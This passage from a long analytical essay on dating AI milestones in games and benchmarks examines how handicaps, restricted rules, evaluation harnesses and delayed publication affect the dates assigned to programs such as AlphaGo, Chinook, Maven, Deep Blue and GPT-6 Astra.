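| The same, against a Protoss specialist | Wins over a leading professional | 19 December 2018 |
| Camera, one map, Protoss only, seven days of training | A loss to MaNa in a single game | Professional level not shown on 24 January 2019 |
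| Camera, tighter action limit, all three races, four maps, anonymous | Grandmaster level in Europe | Between 10 July and 30 October 2019 |
| Champion level with a human-like interface | No result | Not shown |

AI Impacts' date of 2018 for StarCraft belongs in the second row. The fourth row covers a range because DeepMind published the Grandmaster result on 30 October 2019 without saying which day AlphaStar reached that level. Korzekwa wrote on 17 September that suspected AlphaStar accounts had already reached Grandmaster, so AlphaStar had probably reached it with at least one race by then.

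Even for the last row, people can disagree about what "human-like" means. In 2016, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about a program that sees only a video of the screen. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such a program would beat the best players at least half the time by 2021. AlphaStar would not have met that condition even if it had beaten the world champion, because it received lists of units instead of an image.

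### Handicap Go

In Go, unequal players traditionally make a game fair by starting with several of the weaker player's stones already on the board and having the stronger player move first. In March 2012 the program Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, once with a five-stone handicap and once with four. A year later Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, also a 9-dan professional, with four stones. Someone who left out the handicaps could say that programs were beating top-ranked professionals in 2012, five years before AlphaGo beat Ke Jie on equal terms.

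Handicap games can still help to date the lower levels, because amateur grades are set so that one handicap stone roughly makes up for a difference of one grade. Moving first is worth about half a stone, and the stronger player moves first in a handicap game, so four stones make up for about three and a half grades. On the European Go Federation's rating scale, an amateur grade is worth 100 points, a 7-dan amateur is rated 2700 and a 9-dan professional 2940. A program that wins half its games against a 9-dan professional when it receives four stones would be about 350 points weaker, with a rating of 2590, or roughly 6 dan as an amateur. This is around the lower edge of expert level as defined here.

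Several steps in this calculation are uncertain. Professionals keep their grades as they age, so Takemiya, who was 61, and Ishida, who was 64, may both have been weaker than their 9-dan rating implies. If Takemiya had lost the equivalent of one grade since his best years, the estimate for Zen would fall to 5 dan. The rule of one stone per grade is also less reliable against professionals, who play few serious handicap games and have to take risks in them to catch up.

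The wins give only a loose estimate of Zen's strength. A program with a 40% chance in each of Zen's two games would have won both about one time in six. Zen's 20-point margin in the four-stone game is also a poor guide to how many stones it needed. A stone is worth about 13 points, but programs of its kind chose the moves most likely to win, whatever the margin, and often gave away points when they were safely ahead. A long series would give a better estimate if the organiser changed the handicap after each win or loss until the program was winning about half its games.

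### Playing only part of the game

Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five, in which each player controls a character called a hero. In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a team of AI agents, beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Both teams had to choose from 17 heroes, whereas the full game then had well over a hundred. Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind report that OpenAI also simplified some rules, used hand-written code for parts of the agents' play, and did not limit the agents to what a camera would show. DeepMind was a competitor and had a reason to emphasise these differences, but the small pool of heroes alone changes the task, because much of a professional team's skill lies in knowing how more than a hundred heroes work together and against each other.

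OpenAI's agents lost to professionals at a restricted version of Dota 2 in 2018, so they reached champion level in that version between 2018 and 2019. The games against OG don't date champion level in the full game, but they are good evidence that a program could co-ordinate five heroes against the best team in the world.

The restrictions in bridge were more severe. In a normal deal, two pairs bid for the contract, which sets how many tricks the winning pair must take. One member of that pair, the declarer, then plays both partners' cards while the other pair defends. In March 2022 the French company NukkAI tested its program NooK against eight world champions. There was no bidding, and NooK played only as declarer. The champions played the same hands as declarer against the same computer defenders, and NooK did better in 67 of the 80 sets of ten deals.

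If NooK and the champions had been equally good at this task, the chance of a score at least that high would be less than one in a hundred million. NooK's result is therefore much less likely to be luck than BKG's win over Luigi Villa in backgammon. But the challenge left out bidding and defence, which require partners to exchange information through their bids and cards, a large part of bridge. It therefore dates champion-level play to 2022 only for declarer play against those computer defenders, not for bridge as a whole.

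### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

Tests of language models have conditions too. On a single day in September 2026, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, published two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players see a grid of coloured cells and have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Their scores depend on how many levels they complete and how many actions they need compared with people.

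ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and manages its memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's model the same way and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and when the record gets too long, it replaces earlier material with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

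The headline score of 62.7% used the highest reasoning setting, while the 99.9% score used a lower one. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter even with reasoning set to "none", 34 points above its best score on the Standard harness. The 99.9% result cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% result. ARC Prize bases its scores on single runs, so small differences between settings mean little.

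OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already examined why memory matters so much, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the official harness of the time. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work the game out again from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show an even larger effect.

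According to The Decoder, ARC Prize started with a minimal harness because it wanted to measure the model's general ability, not the ingenuity of people who build systems for particular games. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This concern applies much less to the Provider Adapter, because keeping earlier reasoning adds no information about a particular game. It applies more to a third harness that ARC Prize tried with Astra, which let the model write and run its own code. ARC Prize warns that those results reflect the model and its tools together, since the people it tested had no such tools.

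Whether Astra reached human level also depends on which people it has to match. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) counts the benchmark as beaten when a system is at least as efficient as people on games it has never seen, averaged over all the private games. The human baseline for each level was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best person. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) notes that on 14 April 2026 ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median person's number of actions and republished fifteen games, so scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable. The median covers only people who completed the level, so it is a higher standard than the average person who tried.

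On the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize concluded that it had matched and surpassed human efficiency. On the Standard harness, Astra's score of 62.7% falls well short of that level, though it might still beat the average tester. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%, but it gives this figure next to scores on the public games, while Astra's 62.7% comes from a separate, semi-private set. ARC Prize says the public games are harder, so the average tester would probably score more than 48% on the games Astra played, and perhaps more than 62.7%.

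| Human standard | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the people who completed each level | Not shown | September 2026 |
| Average score of everyone tested | Unclear, because the scores come from different games | September 2026 |

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for dating human level. The people in ARC Prize's tests could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning after each move gives the model a handicap they did not have. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies or tracking progress from one model to the next, because it keeps the conditions the same. Comparisons that mix the two cause problems. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored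 62.7%, which is still a very large rise but is below the median person's score.

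## Private results and late publication

ARC Prize published Astra's two scores on the same day, so a historian only has to sort out the test conditions. Many other milestones have several possible dates because the developer tested the system privately and told the public months or years later.

A published milestone usually goes through six steps. The system becomes good enough, often without anyone noticing. The developer tests it privately against a strong player, submits a paper, announces the result and publishes the paper. Someone independent may then check the claim. The private test is normally the best evidence for the achievement date, but it shows only that the system had reached that level by the day of the test.

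Compilations tend to mix the dates of private results with the dates of public ones. AI Impacts dates top-level StarCraft by matches that DeepMind played in 2018 and kept secret for five weeks, but it dates beginner-level checkers by a television broadcast. Lists of public matches can miss secret programs altogether. For its list of games between people and Go programs, computer-go.info often chose a program that had just won a competition against other programs, which a secret program can't do. AlphaGo beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap in October 2015, but a historian using public results that December would have concluded that no program had ever done so. A failure by the best public program therefore sets the early limit of a date bracket only if nobody is keeping a better program secret.

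Dating a milestone by the paper that others cite for it can also give the wrong date. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the first paper on AlphaGo, cites one paper for superhuman play in each of five other games.

| Game | Year of the cited paper | What happened in play |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2002 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
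| Checkers | 1992 | Chinook took the title in 1994 |
| Othello | 1999 | The program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 in 1997 |
| Backgammon | 1996 | TD-Gammon reached champion level between 1991 and 1998, judged by its moves |
| Scrabble | 2002 | The program Maven played leading experts between 1986 and 1998 |

The chess paper appeared five years after the match. The checkers paper appeared the year Chinook lost its first title match to Tinsley, two years before the program took the title. A publication year can therefore be earlier or later than the year a system reached a given level.

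### The closed match with Fan Hui

In October 2015 DeepMind tested AlphaGo in London against Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the previous three European championships. The referee was Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association. Manning recalls in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* that someone phoned to ask whether he was free from 5 to 9 October. DeepMind told him what the event was only after he had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

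The two sides played formal games in the mornings and faster, informal ones in the afternoons. Each player had an hour plus three 30-second overtime periods in the formal games, and only overtime in the informal ones. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal ones 3–2, but the abstract of the 2016 paper gives only the formal score. AlphaGo scored 80% over all ten games, which corresponds to a lead of about 241 Elo points.

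Fan thought he would have done better with more time, but both his wins came in the fast games. This may be chance, since two wins placed at random among the ten games would both land in the fast half 22% of the time.

The few accounts of the match disagree on details, but not in ways that affect the date. Manning says AlphaGo won the first game by 1.5 points, while the paper gives 2.5, and he warns that he didn't write everything down at the time. A University of Alberta course page lists a time limit of two hours plus 60-second overtime periods for the formal games, but Manning is the better source because he was in the room. Outsiders could also check the published moves. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on four of the games, told Manning that AlphaGo's strength was truly impressive.

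*Nature* received the paper on 11 November 2015, 33 days after the last game. It accepted the paper on 5 January 2016 and printed it in the 28 January issue, 111 days after the match. The delay was short but ran across New Year, so a compiler who records only years could date the first win over a professional to either 2015 or 2016.

### AlphaGo's strength between matches

AlphaGo never earned a rating in regular tournament play, so DeepMind's own figures are the only measure of its progress from one match to the next. In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reported ratings for four versions, based on games between programs at five seconds per move.

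| Version | Results against people | When the public learned of the results | DeepMind's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 and 3–2 against Fan Hui, October 2015 | January 2016 | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | During the match | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 against professionals online, around New Year 2017 | January 2017 | 4858 |
| The version of May 2017 | 3–0 against Ke Jie | During the match | No separate rating |
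| AlphaGo Zero | None published | October 2017, from games against other versions | 5185 |

AlphaGo gained 595 rating points in the five months between its first two matches. If it improved steadily, it had gained about 430 of them by the time *Nature* published the paper, and the newer version would have scored 92% against the one in the paper. People who judged AlphaGo by its games against Fan Hui were therefore relying on games played by an older version. Hajin Lee, who had seen the records of those games, doubted that AlphaGo was strong enough to play the world's top professionals, according to Manning's account, last updated on 29 January 2016. About six weeks later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

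That doubt may have been justified for the October version, AlphaGo Fan. Lee Sedol won one game out of five against the March version, which puts him about 241 points below it and about 354 points above AlphaGo Fan. AlphaGo Fan would then have scored about 12% against him. One win is a poor basis for a rating, and gaps between closely related programs may be smaller against people. Still, the figures count against the 2016 paper's claim that AlphaGo already played "at the level of the strongest human players". The Fan Hui match is good evidence that AlphaGo had reached expert level by October 2015, but DeepMind's later ratings suggest that it reached champion level afterwards.

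Reports such as Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) gave the result of each game in the Lee match on the day it was played. But the 2017 paper calls the version that beat Lee "previously unpublished", so other researchers waited 19 months to learn how it differed from the one that beat Fan.

AlphaGo then gained another 1,119 points without playing in public. In the last days of December 2016, an anonymous player began beating top professionals in fast games on Asian Go servers. It had won 60 in a row by 4 January 2017, when DeepMind acknowledged that the player was AlphaGo. In these games it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, more than four months before the May match that AI Impacts uses for its date. Someone who thinks fast online games are too weak a test could still reasonably use the May date.

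An unbeaten run also can't confirm ratings as high as DeepMind's. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row about 5% of the time, so the result is good evidence of a lead of at least about 510 points over the average opponent. DeepMind's ratings and Lee's single win imply that Master was about 1,360 points ahead of Lee. Confirming a lead that large would take thousands of games, because Lee would win only about one in 2,500.

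### The 89 wins in 100 games

Grace's argument for dating top-level Go to 2017 relies on AlphaGo Zero's 89 wins in 100 games against what Wikipedia called "the Ke Jie version". The argument holds only if the May version scores at least 11% against Ke Jie.

Silver and colleagues identify the loser of those 100 games as AlphaGo Master, the program from the online games. If DeepMind had improved Master before May, Zero's lead over the version that played Ke Jie was less than 363 Elo points, and that version's expected score against Zero was more than 11%. The expected score would be 18% if the improvement was 100 points, and 28% if it was 200.

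Luck in the 100 games makes less difference. Zero's true score against Master could plausibly have been as low as 81%, which would raise the threshold from 11% to 19%. In DeepMind's separate ratings, Zero was 327 points ahead of Master, which predicts a score of 87%, close to the 89% it achieved.

Zero's lead over Master may also have been smaller against people. The two shared a network architecture and search method, and Zero may have been especially good at exploiting positions Master misjudged. If their games exaggerated the lead by a factor of 1.7, as the Stockfish self-tests did in chess, the lead against people would be about 214 points, and the May version would have needed to score 23% against Ke Jie.

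The May match can be used to test these thresholds. A program with a 37% chance of winning each game would win all three only about 5% of the time, so 37% is a cautious lower estimate of the May version's chances against Ke Jie. At that estimate, Zero needed to be only about 92 points stronger than the May version to be level with him. If the May version was the same as Master, Zero would have to lose roughly three-quarters of its 363-point lead against people before it fell below Ke Jie's level. That is a far larger share than was lost in the Stockfish tests. The conclusion is therefore fairly safe, although DeepMind published no games between Zero and a person that would test it directly.

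October 2017 is only the date when DeepMind disclosed Zero. The strongest version trained for about 40 days and then played the 100 games. If *Nature* took 78 days from receipt to print, as it did with the 2016 paper, the training had begun by late June.

### Maven's sixteen years

Brian Sheppard began working on Scrabble programs in 1983 and on Maven in 1986. That December, Maven won eight of its ten games in a tournament with a strong field and came second on a tie-break. Sheppard published his full account in 2002, in a journal article and a doctoral thesis. Universiteit Maastricht's *Towards Perfect Play of Scrabble* (2002), the notice of his thesis defence on 5 July, describes a combination of methods that "surpasses the strongest human players". A compiler who dated the milestone by the thesis would place it more than 15 years later than one who used the tournament.

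Sheppard himself seems to favour a date close to the tournament. Maven chose moves by adding the points scored to an estimate of how useful the tiles left on its rack would be, and it learned those estimates by playing against itself. In a short article on how he built the program, Sheppard says a single day of this training took its evaluation "beyond the level of the human champions of the day". He gives no year, but the first version already used about 100 such estimates, so he probably means the champions of 1986 or soon after. As evidence, he cites Maven's competitive games and his comparisons of its moves with experts' moves and written comments.

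But a program can evaluate most positions better than a champion and still lose to one. Sheppard says Maven made serious mistakes in the endgame, when no tiles are left in the bag. It failed to block good spots for its opponent or to leave itself a way to play its last tiles, and he had to replace its whole approach to that phase. The tournament result is also weak evidence for champion level. A program with an even chance of winning each game would win at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time, and another entrant had an equally good record.

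Science News (1997) quotes a very different view from Matthew Ginsberg, who had organised an event for the top programs in seven games, including Scrabble. He said that ten years earlier, "no computers were close to the championship level in any of these games". He may have been generalising without thinking of Maven's tournament. Maven had also stayed out of the Computer Olympiads, where Scrabble programs played one another, and no full account of it was available yet.

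Maven's later matches were public. In 1997 it lost both its games against Adam Logan, one of the best players in North America. In March 1998 it beat a team of the world champion, Joel Sherman, and the runner-up, Matt Graham, by 6–3. It beat Logan 9–5 that July. Its total over the three matches was 15–10, and a program exactly as good as its opponents would do at least that well 21% of the time. Analysis of the July games gives stronger evidence that Maven was better, because it lost about nine points per game to mistakes and Logan lost about 40.

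Maven therefore reached expert level by December 1986 and champion level between then and July 1998. The 2002 publication dates are at least four years too late for both. DeepMind kept the Fan Hui match secret, but Maven's games were public long before Sheppard published the full explanation. A compiler who looks only for papers would miss those games.

### When a delay matters

The drone racer Swift is a more recent case, and its delay was longer than one of AlphaGo's and Maven's and shorter than the other. Researchers at the University of Zurich raced it against three champion human pilots in June 2022 and published the result in *Nature* on 30 August 2023, more than 14 months later. Swift won 15 of the 25 races. Using the paper's year instead of the year of the races dates the milestone one year late. In a crossing of 30 years, a 14-month delay is an error of about 4%, much smaller than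 the uncertainty in most beginner-level dates.

The same delay matters far more where ability grows quickly. If some measure of ability doubles every D months, then over a delay of g months it grows by a factor of

2^(g/D)

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours. It added the result to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 8 May, between 38 and 68 days later, depending on the day of the test.

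The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the doubling time at about four months for a stricter version of the measure that requires success on 80% of tasks. If the 50% horizon grew at the same rate, the best horizon rose by 24% to 47% during METR's delay. If a developer already had a model on that trend, a reader who took 16 hours as the state of the art on 8 May could have underestimated it by four to eight hours.

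The delay can also distort an estimate of how fast models are improving. If the best time horizon doubles from 8 to 16 hours in four months, someone who dates the first level by its test and the second by its publication, 68 days after the test, could get more than six months. In chess, the same delay would change AI Impacts' 49-year crossing by less than half a percent.

The measurement may be a bigger problem than the delay for Mythos Preview. METR says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the model's true horizon in March could have been well above that.

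### Recording both dates

A compilation should list the dates of achievement and disclosure in separate columns, with the evidence for each. For a professional's first loss to a Go program on equal terms, the achievement date would be "by 5–9 October 2015", citing the moves of the formal games and the referee's account. The disclosure date would be "January 2016", citing *Nature*. The achievement date needs the word "by" because AlphaGo may have been strong enough weeks or months before DeepMind invited Fan Hui.

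If only an announcement survives, the compiler should write "by" before the announcement date in the achievement column, and leave the earliest possible date open unless there is evidence of an earlier failure. Without "by", a guess would look like a recorded date. Entries should give the month where possible, since rounding to years can make a delay of weeks look like a year. They should also name the version of the program and say whether anyone outside the developer could check the result.

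Anyone calculating a traversal time can then use the same kind of date at both ends, which removes the error entirely if the two delays were equal.

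## Disputed claims to champion level

A program can qualify as champion level in four ways: by winning a title or a championship match, beating the titleholder, getting a higher rating than every human, or showing over many games that it is reliably stronger than the best players. The choice of test matters little in Go, where AlphaGo's candidate dates all fall in 2016 and 2017. The dates range from 1994 to 1996 in checkers, and from 1997 to about 2010 in chess.

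### Chinook's challenge to Tinsley

Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta began work on the checkers program Chinook in 1989. The next year it finished second in the U.S. championship without losing a game, and it drew all four of its games against the winner, Marion Tinsley. Second place earned it a match with Tinsley for the world title. A high finish among many strong opponents is good evidence of expert level, and this one left only Tinsley clearly ahead of Chinook.

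That player, Marion Tinsley, was exceptional, though, losing only seven games in the last 45 years of his life, two of them to Chinook (Schaeffer, 1996, *Marion Tinsley*). A program could have been better than every other human player and still have fallen short of champion level. In an exhibition match in December 1990, Tinsley beat Chinook by one win to none, with 13 draws.

After Chinook qualified for the title match, the American and English checkers federations decided that computers were ineligible and refused to approve the match. Tinsley gave up his title and signed a contract to play anyway. The federations then created a separate man-machine championship, while the ordinary title passed to Derek Oldbury of England, so "world champion" could now mean the holder of either title.

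Tinsley and Chinook played in London in August 1992. Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. A match score can be turned into an estimated rating lead, with a margin of error on the score:

lead = 400 × log₁₀(S / (1 − S))

margin on S = 1.96 × √(((W + D/4)/N − S²) / N)

S is the program's share of the points, W its wins, D its draws and N the number of games. Chinook's 18½ points from 39 games put it about 18 Elo points behind Tinsley, with a 95% interval from 61 points behind to 25 ahead. One of its four losses was a forfeit in a drawn position, and counting that game as a draw halves the gap to about 9 points. Chinook was therefore very close to champion level in 1992, although it lost the match.

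### The title won by forfeit

The rematch began in Boston on 15 August 1994, and the first six games were draws. According to the University of Alberta, Tinsley said one minute before the seventh game that he had slept badly and wanted to see a doctor. The next morning he resigned the match and the title. Doctors diagnosed cancer the following week, and he died in April 1995. The organisers declared Chinook champion, as their rules required.

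Six draws give almost no evidence about whether Chinook had improved since London. In 1992, 85% of the games were drawn, and two players who draw that often will draw six in a row 37% of the time. The formula above gives a margin of zero when every game is a draw, which makes no sense after six games. Using the spread of results from 1992 instead gives a margin of about 110 Elo points either way. Neither side came closer to winning than Chinook did in the second game, when Tinsley had to find the only move that saved him.

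Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) acknowledge in *Checkers Is Solved* that the unfinished match left open who was the better player. Yet AI Impacts uses that match to date when AI reached the top of the human range, and Science News states that computers "have been able to beat people at checkers since 1994", the year Chinook won the championship. Chinook did beat people that year, but its title is poor evidence that it did.

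Chinook's title defences aren't much better evidence of champion level. After Tinsley withdrew, the organisers replaced him with Don Lafferty, whom Chinook's developers considered the second-best player in the world. He and Chinook won one game each and drew 18, so Chinook kept the title. It won a second match against him in January 1995 by one game to none, with 31 draws. Over the 52 games, Chinook's lead comes to only 7 Elo points, with an interval from −16 to +29, so Lafferty may have been just as strong.

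A much less famous match gives an earlier date. In April 1994, Chinook beat Oldbury, who held the human world title, by three wins to none with nine draws. The two sides agreed to keep the score secret until after the match with Tinsley. The score corresponds to a rating lead of 89 points, with an interval from about +2 to +189, so it just rules out equal strength. By the rule that a program has to beat the titleholder, Chinook had reached champion level by then. But hardly anyone in checkers thought Oldbury was better than Tinsley, who had stopped being champion only because he resigned the title.

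The results against other players are more convincing. In 1994 and 1995 Chinook played 152 games against masters and grandmasters and lost one. By early 1996, the American federation's rating list had Chinook at 2712 and the next player, Ron King, at 2632. The Elo formula predicts that Chinook would score 61% against King. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues describe Chinook as "much stronger than all human players" by 1996, and although they wrote the program, the ratings support them.

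Even so, that list compared Chinook only with players who were still active. AI Impacts' stricter rule for chess uses the highest human rating ever reached. Applying it to checkers would require a reliable rating for Tinsley in his prime. He won his tournaments and title matches by such large margins that Chinook's 80-point lead over Ron King might not have put it above Tinsley's peak.

### What the proof of 2007 settled

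In July 2007 Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides in checkers ends in a draw. They calculated whether each position with one piece left was a win, a loss or a draw, then used those results to solve positions with two pieces, and so on up to ten. The resulting database held 39 trillion positions. Other programs searched forward from the opening until the lines of play needed for the proof reached positions in the database.

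The result is a strategy that never loses from the starting position against any opponent. Schaeffer and his colleagues argued that solving the game would establish computers "once and for all" as better than all fallible humans. They were right about the ability to avoid losing, which no rating or match could establish as firmly.

The stored proof shows how to hold the draw, but it doesn't always show how to win after an opponent's mistake. A program that followed it might have drawn every game against Tinsley, and champions usually keep their titles in a drawn match. Tournaments also choose the first three moves at random, and the proof needed to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings.

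A program that people can't beat from the normal starting position has existed since 2007 at the latest. That year is too late a date for champion level, because Chinook was beating the world's best players more than ten years earlier, even though it didn't play perfectly.

### Deep Blue's six games

Chinook had to qualify for its title match, but Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov without qualifying. IBM paid for the event, and Chabris points out in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov's world title was not at stake. Deep Blue therefore never won a chess title, and the first test applies to it only if an exhibition match counts.

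Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by 4–2. Deep Blue won the opening game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer at tournament speed, but its score over the six games corresponds to a rating 120 Elo points below Kasparov's. IBM's team then doubled the machine's speed to about 200 million positions per second and hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to find gaps in its knowledge of chess. Deep Blue won the rematch, in New York in May 1997, by 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

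That is 58.3% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points. The margin of error on the score is about 27 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −140 to +310. The method is rough for so few games, but a better one would still give a wide interval. The result is consistent with a machine far stronger than Kasparov or one that would usually lose to him.

Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 is weak evidence that it was the stronger player. If two equal players draw half their games, a given player will score at least 3½ out of 6 about 39% of the time. A player rated 100 points lower, with a similar share of draws, would do so about 10% of the time. Deep Blue would have had to keep scoring 58% for about 65 games before the confidence interval excluded equal strength.

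The games give more reason for doubt. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) asked whether a computer was now better at chess than any human, and answered, "No, at least not yet." They thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to use his chances. He missed at least one win in the fourth game and had the better position for much of the fifth. In the sixth, he made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move, probably by playing two planned moves in the wrong order, and resigned after 19 moves.

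In the second game, Deep Blue outplayed Kasparov from the start, and he resigned. Chess fans on the internet then found that he could have forced a draw by giving check repeatedly. A draw would have made the final match score 3–3 if the later games had gone the same way. They might well have gone differently, because Kasparov said the game had left a scar and cost him his usual concentration.

A week after the match, Keene (1997) argued in *How Kasparov lost* that Kasparov had defeated himself by letting the machine's calculating power awe him. This explains the result but doesn't invalidate it, since nerves and missed wins also decide title matches between people. However, an unusual collapse limits how far anyone can generalise from the score, because Kasparov might not have collapsed again.

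Schaeffer and Plaat also objected that Deep Blue had played only one top opponent. They thought the quieter style of Anatoly Karpov, Kasparov's rival, might have given it trouble. Chinook, by contrast, had played most of the leading checkers players by the time it retired, so one opponent's poor form could not explain its record.

### Kasparov's complaints and IBM's replies

Kasparov's most serious complaint was that people might have helped the machine. In the second game, Deep Blue turned down a chance to win material and made a quiet bishop move that gave Kasparov no counterplay. He said only the best players in the world could find such a move. He could not understand how the same machine then missed what he called an easy draw. After the third game, he compared Deep Blue's play to the "hand of God" goal that Diego Maradona scored against England with his hand.

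If a grandmaster had chosen that move, the match could not be used to date any machine's level. But Schaeffer and Plaat explained the move simply as a result of Deep Blue's search. Deep Blue first preferred a queen move that won material. As it searched deeper, it found that Kasparov would get good play in return, and the move's score fell. After about 15 minutes instead of its usual three, it switched to the bishop move, which kept the gains without allowing Kasparov that play. Deep Blue could search deeply enough to find all of this, but the drawing line was slightly too long for it, and Kasparov missed that line too.

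Chabris reports that the match's appeals committee and almost all independent observers found no cheating. But the committee was not fully independent, because IBM both competed and paid the match officials. Schaeffer and Plaat did not doubt the officials' honesty, but they agreed that the arrangement invited suspicion. They noted that Kasparov had not objected to it in 1996, when he won.

Kasparov next demanded the logs, the printed record of what the machine had calculated before each move. IBM gave his side the log for the disputed move after the match, but his spokesman said it lacked the information they needed. Later in May, Kasparov wrote that he still did not have the complete printouts. IBM eventually published the logs online. They make the innocent explanation easier to check, although a sceptic could object that IBM had held them in the meantime. Running the machine again on the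 same positions would have been a stronger test.

Kasparov also had no games by the 1997 machine to study, while IBM's team could study everything he had published. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, had played exhibition games around the country, but it was a poor guide to the full machine. A Usenet post by Tueschen (1998), quoting another user's report on Deep Blue, gives a reason for the secrecy. IBM's team had first assembled the machine only two weeks before the match and was unlikely to hand over games played while it was still fixing the software. That is a fair reason, but Kasparov still had to prepare without having seen the machine play. IBM's staff could also alter the machine between games, which *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, emphasizes.

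Kasparov wanted a ten-game rematch with an independent organiser and offered to play for a winner-take-all prize. IBM's team had taken offence at his hints about cheating and would not commit to a rematch. "There are a lot of great chess players," Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, told The New York Times (1997), in *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters*. IBM then retired the machine. *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history, calls the result "a resounding victory" but claims only that Deep Blue was the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match under standard time controls. That claim is true, but it is much narrower than saying that Deep Blue was the better player.

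The refusal of a rematch matters more for dating than the other complaints do, because it meant nobody could measure the strongest chess machine in the world any further. A rematch would have shown whether a prepared Kasparov could win easily, as he had in 1996. It would probably not have settled the question, since ten more games at the same score would have given an interval of about −90 to +240 for those games alone.

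### Fritz on a laptop

Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, later made a claim that seems to undermine Deep Blue's win. While preparing for a match against the program Deep Fritz, planned for 2001, he went through the six Deep Blue games with Fritz running on his laptop. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine* (2018), he writes that Fritz was "simply playing better than Deep Blue". He reports that Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten when the move depended on deep calculation, and usually a slightly better one when it depended on judgement. He is "absolutely convinced" that Kasparov was still much the stronger player in 1997.

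This newer version of Fritz had about four more years of development. If Kramnik was right, programs on ordinary computers had caught up with Deep Blue by about 2001. That alone doesn't show that Deep Blue was weaker than Kasparov, since both could have been weaker than the new Fritz.

In 2002 Kramnik drew an eight-game match with Deep Fritz, which ran on a more powerful computer than his laptop. He had led by two games before blundering a piece. If that version of Deep Fritz was stronger than Deep Blue and no stronger than Kramnik, the world champion, Deep Blue was probably below champion level. But a drawn eight-game match leaves an uncertainty of nearly 200 Elo points either way, and Kramnik doesn't list the moves he compared.

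In 1997, Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, told The New York Times that the current version of Fritz found 80% of Deep Blue's moves within about a minute and most of the others after six to eight hours. It could not find a handful of moves, perhaps 1%, even with strong hints from Friedel and Kasparov. Friedel wanted to know what Deep Blue had that Fritz lacked, which suggests he was not looking for excuses.

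Agreement on most moves is weak evidence of equal strength, because many moves in a chess game are obvious and a single less obvious one can decide the result. A better comparison would have a strong modern program grade every move by both players in all six games, as rollouts did for TD-Gammon in backgammon. This could show whether Kasparov played better in the match, though six games might still be too few to show who would have played better over a year.

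### 1997 or 2006

Deep Blue never had a rating. Kasparov was rated 2820 before the rematch, so the match score implies a rating of about 2878 for the machine, with an interval from roughly 2680 to 3130. The middle of that range is above Kasparov's later peak of 2851, but the bottom is far below it. Müller and Schaeffer give each chapter of their history a round rating, apparently for the best machines of the period. Their ratings are 2750 for 1996–97 and 2850 for 1998–2003, and first reach 3000 in the chapter that begins in 2004.

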